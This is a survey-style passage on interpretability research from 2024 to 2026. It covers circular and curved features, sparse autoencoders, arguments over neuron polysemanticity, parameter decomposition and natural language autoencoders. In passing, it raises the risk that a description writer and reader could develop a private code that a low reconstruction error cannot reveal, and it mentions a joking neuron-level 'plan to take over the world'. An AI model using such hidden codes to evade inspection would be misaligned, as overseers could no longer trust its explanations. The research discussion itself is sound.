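The SAEs described so far assign each latent a single direction, which would be the wrong unit if a model used a plane to represent one thing. In this section, "feature" means something the model itself represents, and the question is whether a feature can need more than one dimension.

### Days of the week in a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function that turns some of the possible inputs into a list of numbers. Anyone could write two ordinary features side by side and call the result two-dimensional, so the definition needs a way to exclude such pairs. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it in either of two ways:

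- The parts are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of a place might be.
- The parts are never active together, as with breeds of dog if each breed has its own direction.

A feature that splits in neither way is irreducible. Seven days spaced evenly around a circle are close to irreducible. Their two coordinates are not independent, because when the first is 1 the second must be 0, and some dependence remains however the circle is rotated. To test for the other kind of split, Engels and colleagues measure how often a single direction, after a shift, gives a value near zero. With seven breeds on seven axes, the axis for one breed gives zero for the other six, or 86%. For the days, the points that give zero must lie on a straight line, which can pass through at most two of the seven, or 29%. Real activations are scattered, so in practice both tests give a degree rather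 than a yes or no.

SAEs helped to find the circles. The sparsity penalty favours many latents with similar directions, each covering a short stretch of a circle, because two latents describing positions in the plane would both have to be active at most positions. Engels and colleagues sorted GPT-2's latents into 1,000 clusters by the similarity of their decoder directions and rebuilt the model's activations from one cluster at a time. In three clusters, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century formed rings in the right order. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on a combined score for irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had rings for days and months. The researchers found few other interpretable examples, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

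### Three days after Friday

A circle suits calendar arithmetic. If Monday is at 0° and each later day is 360/7 ≈ 51.4° further round, Friday is at 205.7°, with coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). Adding three days means rotating by 154.3°, which gives 360°, the same as 0°, so the answer is Monday. On a straight line numbered 0 to 6, the same sum gives 4 + 3 = 7, and the model would need another step to get back to 0.

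Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 prompts about days and 125 of 144 similar prompts about months. The researchers then moved the starting day's activation to another day's point on the circle and set its components outside the circle's plane to their averages. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as effectively as replacing the token's entire activation vector.

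This shows that the model gets the starting day from the circle, but not that it adds by rotating. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 of the 49 day questions right. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses a different method. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 + 8 = 14 as ordinary numbers and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from that question into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Copying in the other direction also worked.

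Llama does use circles for the addition, but their periods suit decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, for example, 14 is in the same place as 4. Feucht and colleagues traced the sums to 28 neurons in one layer, and the model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. A model could rotate from Friday to Monday, but that isn't the method they found in Llama, so the shape of a representation alone is a poor guide to the computation.

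### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traced both in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit. It receives tokens rather than characters, so it must work out how many characters the line already contains.

The average activation vectors for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than lying along a single direction. It takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance, although a linear probe predicted the count very accurately (R² = 0.985). Ten latents from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, cover the curve in overlapping stretches. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65. Replacing the activations within those six dimensions with those for a different count changed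 whether the model broke the line.

The extra dimensions help the model compare the count with the line width. Attention compares vectors using dot products. If both quantities were lengths along one direction, the dot product would multiply them. With a count of 45, the product would be 2,250 for a width of 50 and 4,500 for a width of 100, so it would be larger for the line with far more room left.

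On a circle, the dot product depends on the angle between the two vectors instead. Suppose each character takes up 2°, and an attention head rotates the count forward by five characters. A count of 45 then lines up with a width of 50, and the dot product of the two unit vectors is 1. With a width of 100, the vectors are 100° apart and the dot product is −0.17. The head can detect that five characters remain, whatever the line width.

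Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this on the real curve, each with a different offset. The model needs several heads because one gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. A curve can also fit 150 distinguishable positions, which on a straight line would either be too close together or require some very large activations.

This is stronger evidence for a multidimensional feature than the weekday circles are, because it explains what the model does with the extra dimensions. The researchers first noticed the mechanism as interactions between latents. It can also be described that way, but the description needs extra pieces, which they call a "complexity tax". The curve is a simpler description, but they had to know which quantity to plot before they could draw it.

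### Steering along the curve

If a feature is curved, steering in a straight line can move a model's activations to values they would not normally take. On the circle above, the point halfway between Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is less than a quarter of the radius from the centre.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, covered this kind of geometry in *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026). For one of the papers behind it, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the average activation vectors for each answer in a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B. As they moved the activations along the curve, the model's most likely answer passed through the days of the week in order. When they moved the activations along a straight line instead, the answer jumped between days that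 aren't neighbours, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day. Distances along the curve also correlated more strongly with differences in the model's output than straight-line distances did (0.99 against 0.89 for days, and 0.89 against 0.53 for months).

But one can draw a smooth curve through any seven points, so the stretches between the days of the week may represent nothing in the model. Engels and colleagues had some evidence that they do represent something. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

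Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this more thoroughly in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a clock time moved a day's vector around the ring by at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Steering the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by about a minute at most, while a push of the same size in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

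They also steered at layer 2 instead of near the output. The model's behaviour then changed in steps, hardly at all near each day and quickly in between. So the smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues saw came partly from steering late, when little computation remains. Steering along the curve may still be the better way to control the output, but its success doesn't show that the model represents anything between Monday and Tuesday.

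This evidence suggests that the weekdays are more like seven directions sharing a plane, as the five features did in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. This doesn't explain the calendar order, but Gupta and colleagues cite work showing that correlations in training data can produce it. They also note that weekdays are discrete, so their result may not apply to colours or other quantities that vary continuously.

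### Latents that tile a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how SAEs represent features that form curves or surfaces. Ideally, a small fixed group of latents would span the space that contains the curve, and the same group would be active along the whole curve. At the other extreme, each latent covers its own stretch and the latents hardly overlap. They call the case in between "dilution", where many partly redundant latents cover the curve and no small group is enough.

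Suppose twelve latents point in directions 30° apart around a circle, and each is active within 45° of its own direction. About three are active at any point on the circle, although a plane has only two dimensions. Each latent covers a quarter of the circle, so someone who inspects only one will find a detector for a few neighbouring values and no sign of a circle.

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, mostly with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For quantities such as temperature, age and year, they built groups of latents by repeatedly adding the one that explained the most of what remained. The groups kept improving well after they had more latents than the curve had dimensions, which is the sign of dilution. For years, most of the SAEs had some latents that were active for years with the same final digit and others that carried information about the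 decade. The year 1987 might therefore activate one latent for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s, neither of which shows that the years lie on a single curve.

The researchers could recover some of these groups afterwards. Grouping latents by the similarity of their decoder directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed to separate the known latents for colours, days and temperatures. Grouping them by their patterns of activity worked better, because latents on the same curve tend either to be active together or not to be active at the same time. This approach also found an unexpected group that tracks measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

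Bhalla and colleagues argue that tiling explains several disappointing results with SAEs. If many sets of latents can cover the same curve, separate training runs may learn different sets. Latents from different SAEs generally matched poorly, but the geometry the SAEs captured for any one curve was very similar, which fits what Gerasimov and colleagues found for unstable latents. Curves don't explain every failure, however, since absorption occurs even when the features are ordinary directions. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire still calls direction-based methods useful, as long as researchers remember their limits.

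### The Linear Centroids Hypothesis

Another objection would apply even if every feature were one-dimensional. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out that a direction can separate two kinds of input without affecting the output, as (1, −1) did in the neural spam filter from the first section. They propose looking for directions in how the network responds to an input instead of in the network's activations.

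Their "centroid" summarises that response. For each coordinate entering some part of the network, it records how fast the outputs change as the coordinate changes, added up over all the outputs. The same spam filter shows how this works. Just before its one neuron acts, the stream is (x₁, x₂), and the final score is

x₁ + x₂ + ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2).

For the spam email, at (3, 1), the neuron is active and the score rises by 2 per unit of x₁ and 3 per unit of x₂, so the centroid is (2, 3). For the lunch email, at (4, −3), the neuron is inactive, so the centroid is (1, 1).

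To test the idea, Walker and colleagues coloured small pictures of clothing and varied how well the colour predicted the type of garment. They report that a linear probe was less likely to pick up colour as a spurious feature from the centroids than from the activations.

Their criticism is correct about probes, but researchers could already address the problem with ablation and steering. Centroids can also miss something the network uses. The filter's last step is a dot product with (1, 1), so at that point every email has the same centroid, (1, 1), although the verdict depends entirely on how far the email's vector extends in that direction. The proposal still identifies features with directions, though in a different space, so it doesn't favour curves over directions.

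### What would refute the linear representation hypothesis?

The view that features are directions can accommodate circular features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah wrote that the earlier statement of the linear representation hypothesis had conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. He considers the second much more important. Linearity requires that features combine by adding their vectors, and that strengthening a feature lengthens its vector without changing its meaning. A circle can satisfy both conditions. Every point on it gives a direction with a fixed meaning, so the circle amounts to an infinite collection of one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense.

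The weekday results fit this account quite well. When Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the vectors stayed near one day's direction rather than falling between the two. They also became shorter, by 21% to 27% when the prompt gave both days equal weight. But if a feature really is continuous, accepting this reply means giving up the idea of a definite list, because no particular set of directions on the curve is the right one.

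Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can also argue that a representation may look nonlinear because researchers have chosen the wrong feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were right only 62% to 75% of the time, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. Finding the better feature was a real discovery in this case, but defenders can use the same argument to explain away any counterexample. Lee and colleagues counted 447 papers that used the hypothesis's name in 2025, up from two in 2022, and many assumed it was true in order to justify their methods.

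They propose that researchers fix the model, the layer, the feature, the data and an acceptable error before testing. A feature counts as linearly represented if a linear readout stays within that error. That the model uses the feature is a separate claim. This makes the hypothesis testable one feature at a time, but it doesn't settle the dispute about curves, because Haiku's character count would pass the readout test at any reasonable error even though the model stores it on a curve.

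*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) adds that anyone making a claim about representations must specify which ones count as the same. For example, stretching a plane in one direction turns a circle of days into an ellipse and changes the angles between the days, but a straight line can still separate any two groups of days that were separable before.

One version of the hypothesis says that every feature is a single direction. One feature that a model uses and that needs several dimensions would refute this claim, and the character count is a strong candidate. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a version of this claim "almost certainly false" for transformers. No counterexample can refute the weaker claim that some features are directions.

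Olah's version would fail if making a feature stronger turned it into a different feature, or if features did not combine by addition. Small recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence one step at a time, may already be an example outside transformers. In a 2024 study by Róbert Csordás and others, cited by Lee and colleagues, these networks stored a token's position in concentric layers, like an onion, so a vector's length indicated position rather than strength. Olah thinks researchers would have to go "back to the drawing board" if large language models turned out to do this widely.

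## Neurons, weights and sentences as rival units, 2025 to 2026

Researchers built SAEs because they believed a language model's own neurons were too polysemantic to study one by one. In 2026 several groups rechecked this and found neurons much easier to work with than most of the field had assumed. Others looked for units in the model's weights, or replaced the list of units with written sentences. In this work, "feature" still means something the model itself represents, and the dispute is about how to divide up the model to find it.

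### Subject-verb agreement in 100 neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with SAE latents in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Some sentences were harder because a second noun came between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". The score was the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one.

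The team ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this score. They took the change in a neuron's activation when the subject switched between singular and plural, and multiplied it by the rate at which the score changes with that activation. They kept the top-ranked neurons as a circuit, set all the others to their average activations, and calculated

faithfulness = (score with only the circuit − score with nothing) / (score of the full model − score with nothing),

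where "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. If the full model scores 4, the circuit alone scores 3.8 and nothing scores 0.5, faithfulness is 3.3/3.5, or about 0.94. They also did the reverse and set only the circuit's neurons to their averages. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the score should then fall to about 0.5.

About 200 neurons, out of more than 450,000 in the model, did almost perfectly on both checks, and about 100 were enough to control the choice of verb. Circuits made of SAE latents were no sparser. In another task, the model had to identify the state a city is in and then name that state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented the state, and steering them changed the answer.

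Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they measured neurons at the MLP's output, where the contributions of all the neurons have already been summed. A neuron's activation is a single number, which the MLP multiplies by a vector of output weights before adding the result to the residual stream. If the activation is 5 and the weights are (0.6, 0.8), the neuron's contribution is (3, 4). In Llama, this contribution has 4,096 numbers. Measuring the activations before this step made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

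However, a sparse circuit doesn't require monosemantic neurons. A neuron could be among the 100 that matter for agreement and do something unrelated when the model processes a recipe. Agreement is also an easy case, with four sentence patterns and two possible answers. The result removes one argument for SAEs, that circuits made of neurons are hopelessly large, but reveals little about what each neuron means.

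### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

A transcoder works like an SAE, except that it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Researchers use transcoders to trace circuits, assuming that latents are easier to interpret than the neurons they replace.

Many of these latents are near copies of single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They counted a latent as a copy if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity above about 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In the late layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model, copies made up 5.9% of the latents but 57.9% of all latent activations. In the largest, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%. Early layers had few copies.

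The copies were also far more stable than the other latents. In one comparison, the researchers trained transcoders with about 32,000 latents from different random seeds. Of the 8,100 latents that copied neurons, 7,600 (94%) had a close match in the other run, compared with only about 9% of the rest. Paulo and Belrose had found that most SAE latents change with the seed, and here most of the latents that recurred were copies of neurons. That share fell in larger transcoders. With a million latents, slightly less than half of the recurring latents were copies, so a transcoder can find some stable structure that no single neuron matches.

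A neuron that a transcoder copies need not be meaningful. An MLP's output is a sum of contributions from its neurons, so copying the most active ones is an easy way to predict it. The copying does show that a transcoder often gains nothing by combining neurons, even though it can combine them in any way that helps.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only the strongest neurons at each token, about 50, and added a learned linear correction. The model's predictions then stayed closer to the original's than with a transcoder, although the transcoder reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems not to affect the model's behavior.

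Latents still had a clear advantage on two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases tested, the passage that most activated the best latent contained the phrase, compared with close to zero for neurons. Gurnee and colleagues had also found superposition in compound words in 2023, so this is probably a real limit of single neurons. The limit may be less severe in larger models, since neurons reached 20.1% in a version of Gemma 4 that has many more of them.

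### A V-shape detector

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, made the much broader claim that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition and that most neurons make sense as they are. He had helped produce some of that evidence as a co-author of *Zoom In*.

The best-known example was neuron 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1, which *Zoom In* had described as responding to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks that it detects V shapes. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a point. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds fox faces and V-shaped flames to the list, and notes that rounded shapes lower the neuron's activation. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* also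 lists the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

Anyone who looks for a link between cats and cars after the fact will find one, because by Watanabe's theorem any two things share as many properties as any other two. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes an invented neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, among other things, all of which are made in Italy. The V-shape explanation is better than a coincidental link like this because it also covers flames and pool tables and predicts which images should lower the activation. Drawings of bare V shapes at many angles, like the drawn curves that Cammarata and colleagues used in 2020, would test it more directly.

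*Zoom In* had also shown a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons. Olah and colleagues took this to mean the network was storing "car" there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. This is a strong objection to the example, because storing a feature in superposition is useful only if something can read it back.

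He then asked why the last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons. When he retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn, he found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had neurons for broad categories, such as many kinds of car, while the larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. The small versions did not have more mixtures like "cat plus car", as they should have if networks combine unrelated things when they run short of neurons.

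The comparison of sizes is the best argument in the essay because the results could have contradicted it. But the comparison covers only one family of image classifiers, and "easy to interpret" is a looser standard than the one applied to the curve detectors, which researchers tested for months.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata proposes, as an alternative to superposition, that neurons branch out from one pattern to related ones as they learn, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Watching the neuron develop during training shows how each step led to the next, while somebody who saw only the finished neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture.

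The two explanations make different predictions about what shares a neuron. Under superposition, two features can share a neuron if they rarely occur together, whether or not they are related. Under recursive generalization, the things that share a neuron are related, at least in how the network processes them.

thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes a case in which Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. The neuron responded to "pr", to strings of base64 characters from web addresses, and to some Bengali. When he decoded the strings, they were words with "pr" in them too.

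Cammarata acknowledges that some neurons look polysemantic, but says this may be because the tools or the explanation are poor, the network learned badly, the neuron took on more functions, or there is superposition. An audit tool reported that a neuron for the Titanic had unrelated functions, but the tool had looked only at the text before each token, and in many of those cases the next word was "boat".

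### Three percentages with three meanings

The numbers that made the essay famous look like a huge improvement in three years, but they don't measure the same thing.

| Model | Year | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | 1.7% | neurons interpretable by an OpenAI project's most generous measure |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | about 70% | neurons, in a sample of 500, with one main meaning |
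| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | about 90% | neuron poles with one main job |

The 2023 figure comes from an OpenAI project that Cammarata started, which introduced the automated scoring that researchers later applied to SAE latents. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that GPT-4 described all 307,200 of the model's neurons, and that over 1,000 of them, about 0.3%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Cammarata gives 1.7% as the share under the project's most generous measure.

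A description can score poorly even if the neuron has one main meaning. Suppose that, over 1,000 tokens, a neuron has an activation of 10 on one mention of the Titanic, 1 on each of 200 tokens about other ships and voyages, and 0 on the rest. The description "the Titanic" identifies the strongest activation but misses the 200 weak ones, so predictions based on it have a correlation of only about 0.61 with the real activations, and the neuron would not be among those that scored 0.8. By the 2026 standard, its main meaning is the Titanic, with ships as a related offshoot.

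The 70% figure, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, is at least for the same model as the 1.7% figure, GPT-2 XL. Sampling 500 neurons gives it a margin of error of about four percentage points. Part of the rise from 1.7% must come from better explanations, since Cammarata now had modern AI tools to help him. It is unclear how much comes from the easier standard, because nobody seems to have applied both standards to the same neurons.

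For Qwen3-32B, the audit counted each neuron's positive and negative poles separately. A neuron in a modern language model computes two dot products. One, the gate, passes through a function that keeps positive values and shrinks negative ones almost to zero. The neuron multiplies the result by the other dot product, which can have either sign. With a gate of 3, the activation is about 5.7 if the second value is 2 and about −5.7 if it is −2. The two poles can respond to different things.

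If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles will have one main job in 81% of neurons. Even these neurons have two jobs, one per pole, unless the poles are related. The other poles in the audit had either two related jobs (about 7% of all poles) or no explanation yet (2% to 4%).

Cammarata acknowledges much of this, calling the essay an informal working hypothesis and the audit preliminary. He says the share with one job varies with how weak activations are treated, how deep the layer is and what counts as "one thing". He would rather not have given a single score, but early reviewers felt lost without one.

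### Nanda's objections and the technical paper

Some OpenAI employees called the essay historic. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture". He thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

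This objection is hard to answer by looking at more neurons, because it concerns how to count a neuron's features. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) treats polysemanticity as widespread and uses AI agents to split the texts that activate a neuron into several clusters of meaning. Cammarata might count a neuron for "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" as one branching feature, while *NeuronScope* might split it into three clusters.

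Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed on 10 November and dealt with the problem by counting each neuron's "modes". Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) traced which earlier neurons caused a neuron to activate and which later parts of the model used its output, then grouped its activations by these connections. Each group is a mode, so two texts on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in both. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. They found exceptions, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and concluded that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

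The researchers studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so their paper isn't a check on the 90% figure. It does help justify the essay's emphasis on strong activations. When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on every pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. But this is an average, so it could hide serious damage to something the model rarely does.

Their descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would activate in a passage, but the passages used for comparison were random text. An explanation that is much too broad can pass such a test, as the description "stop" showed for SAE latents. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron, replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The simulations repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The researchers also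 used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture what makes a neuron activate most strongly.

### What a neuron adds to the stream

A neuron can respond to unrelated things and still have a consistent effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron is active in a question about a password-cracking tool and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases what the neuron adds to the residual stream makes the word "John" more likely. The neuron looks polysemantic if one considers only when it activates, and an automated description based on that alone didn't mention John.

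The example comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases, so it can't be compared with Cammarata's share of poles. The estimate also suggests that some of the disagreement over polysemanticity comes from looking at different ends of the same neuron.

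Nanda also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. The Hindustan Times article illustrates this with a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Somebody could label both neurons correctly and still miss what they do together. The example is silly, but Hinton and colleagues raised the same problem in 1986, when they warned that labelling single units can give an illusion of understanding.

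Shone and Dunlap found some evidence on this point in factual recall. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, so a fact was usually not held by a single neuron. But the neurons involved generally represented related concepts, which would make their combination easier to interpret than one of pointed objects and socks. Facts are a fairly easy test, though, because people already know which concepts are related to a fact.

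In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers chose neurons from descriptions and examples, then used them to detect harmful text and steer models. The neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled data. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

### Clean neurons and superposition

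If Cammarata is right about neurons, there is still superposition, but in the residual stream instead of among the neurons. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, which all write to a stream with 1,600 dimensions. If every neuron had exactly one meaning, the layer would add 6,400 meaningful directions to a space with room for only 1,600 at right angles. The directions would have to overlap, which is superposition by the usual definition.

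Cammarata's evidence therefore bears on whether features share neurons, the question in *Zoom In*, much more than on whether they share dimensions in the residual stream, where Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs. The success of those SAEs doesn't settle the second question either, because dictionary learning can recover interpretable features even without superposition, as Barez and colleagues point out.

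Neurons also cover only part of a transformer. Attention has no step like ReLU that acts on each number separately, so it has no natural neurons. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts that researchers will need several tools. He considers MLPs already fairly easy to study and expects researchers to use a different method, parameter decomposition, for attention.

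### Units in the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up a network's weights, which are the same for every input, whereas all the methods described so far divide up its activations, which the network computes from a given input. Goodfire lists two main papers on it, both by Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues: *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025) and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (May 2026).

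The method writes each table of weights as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece reads one direction from its input and writes along one direction in its output. Take a table that turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂). One way to split it is:

- Piece A computes x₁ + x₂ and writes it to the first output.
- Piece B computes x₁ − x₂ and writes it to the second output.

The table can also be split into pieces C and D. C reads only x₁ and adds it to both outputs. D reads only x₂, adds it to the first output and subtracts it from the second. Both splits add up to the same table. However, only A contributes on the input (2, 2) and only B on (2, −2), while C and D are both needed on both inputs. If most inputs resemble these two, A and B are the better description, because the network uses fewer pieces on each input.

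Training looks for pieces that add up to the original weights, with few of them important on any one input and the rest removable without changing the model's output. In the 2025 version, a small extra network estimates the importance of each piece on each input, from 0 to 1. The procedure then multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and penalises any change in the model's output. A piece with an importance of 0 can therefore end up anywhere between fully removed and intact. The number is random because two pieces that cancel each other out would look harmless if the procedure always removed them together.

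The first goal requires the pieces to account for all the weights. This gives parameter decomposition an advantage over SAEs, which can leave a large part of the activations unexplained. Researchers usually test these methods on a toy network whose mechanisms they already know. The 2025 method recovered those mechanisms more reliably than an earlier version, which needed a lot of compute and was very sensitive to its settings.

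A single mechanism may use several pieces, so a further step groups them, and the result depends on how that step measures similarity. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner kept the decomposition fixed and changed only this measure. Mayner had predicted that comparing the pieces' effects on the output would best recover the known mechanisms of a toy network, but grouping pieces that tend to be important on the same inputs worked better. Language models have no such set of known mechanisms against which to check a prediction like this. The standard language model in this work has 67 million weights, a tiny fraction of the size of the models that Cammarata examined.

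### Activations turned into sentences

In May 2026 Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation vector with text instead of an SAE's few active latents, so it needs no list of units. One language model, the writer, turns the vector into a description, and a second, the reader, has to rebuild the vector from the description alone.

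The spam email's vector in the first section was (3, 4). If the writer produces "a strong offer of something free" and the reader reconstructs (2.9, 4.1), the squared error is 0.02. If the writer produces "an invitation to lunch", the reader might reconstruct the lunch email's vector, (4, −3), and the error is 50. Back-propagation can't pass through a choice of words in the ordinary way, so the writer learns by reinforcement. It tries out descriptions, and training makes those that lead to good reconstructions more likely. Nobody has to supply correct explanations, which is why the title calls them unsupervised.

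Earlier methods also put activations into words. Patchscopes, for example, inserts an activation into another prompt and has a model describe it, but does not check the description against the activation. The reader provides that check and also allows a causal test, in which researchers edit a description, use the reader to turn both versions into vectors, and steer the original model with the difference.

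However, a description can be useful to the reader without being true. Suppose the writer produces "a strong offer of something free from a bank", where "from a bank" is invented. If the reader ignores that detail, the reconstruction is just as good, so training doesn't push the writer to remove it. Training could also produce a private code between the writer and reader, in which "urgent" doesn't have its usual meaning. A low reconstruction error rules out neither problem. Researchers can compare a description with the text the model was reading, but this helps least when the description is about something that isn't in the text, and those descriptions are the most interesting.

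Describing activations in sentences avoids some of the problems with a fixed list of latents. A description can mention Einstein, science or both, so nobody has to decide in advance whether "Einstein" gets its own latent. But the same activation can have several good descriptions, and a phrase in one of them may not correspond to any separate part of the model. Writing a paragraph for every activation also takes far more computation than running an SAE's encoder once.

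## The definitions in use at the end of 2026

Researchers in 2026 use "feature" for at least seven things: a step in a network's own algorithm, a property of the input, a direction, a sparse-autoencoder latent, a node in a circuit, a "geometric structure" linked to a concept, and a change in how a network learns. In this section, the word's meaning follows the definition under discussion.

### What each definition counts

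The most ambitious definition treats a trained network as a program and a feature as one of the program's variables. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit to explain what they could see. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not commit to what form a feature takes in the activations.

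Variables of this kind are hard to find even in tiny networks. One much-studied network adds whole numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock, and one of its layers must multiply two quantities, x and y. Researchers checked the layer on every possible input and concluded that it multiplied, without explaining how. Researchers later suggested that it used the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, with the squares approximated by straight-line pieces. A closer study found that it approximates an integral that gives the right value. All three descriptions fit the layer's outputs, but the last two describe different steps.

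Most work on language models uses a less demanding definition, in which a feature is a property of the input that the model represents and that researchers can manipulate. Ronge and colleagues adopt a version of this for SAE latents, requiring that a latent activate reliably in response to a human concept in the input and that changing the latent change the same concept in the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following Harding, set three conditions for activations to represent a property: the activations must carry information about it, the model must use that information, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. To check the last condition, researchers copy the relevant activations from an input that has the property into a run on an input that lacks it, and see whether the model makes the corresponding mistake.

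*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) also defines a feature as a pattern in the input that a layer encodes. It uses "feature vector" for the direction that encodes the pattern and "feature activation" for how strongly the pattern is present.

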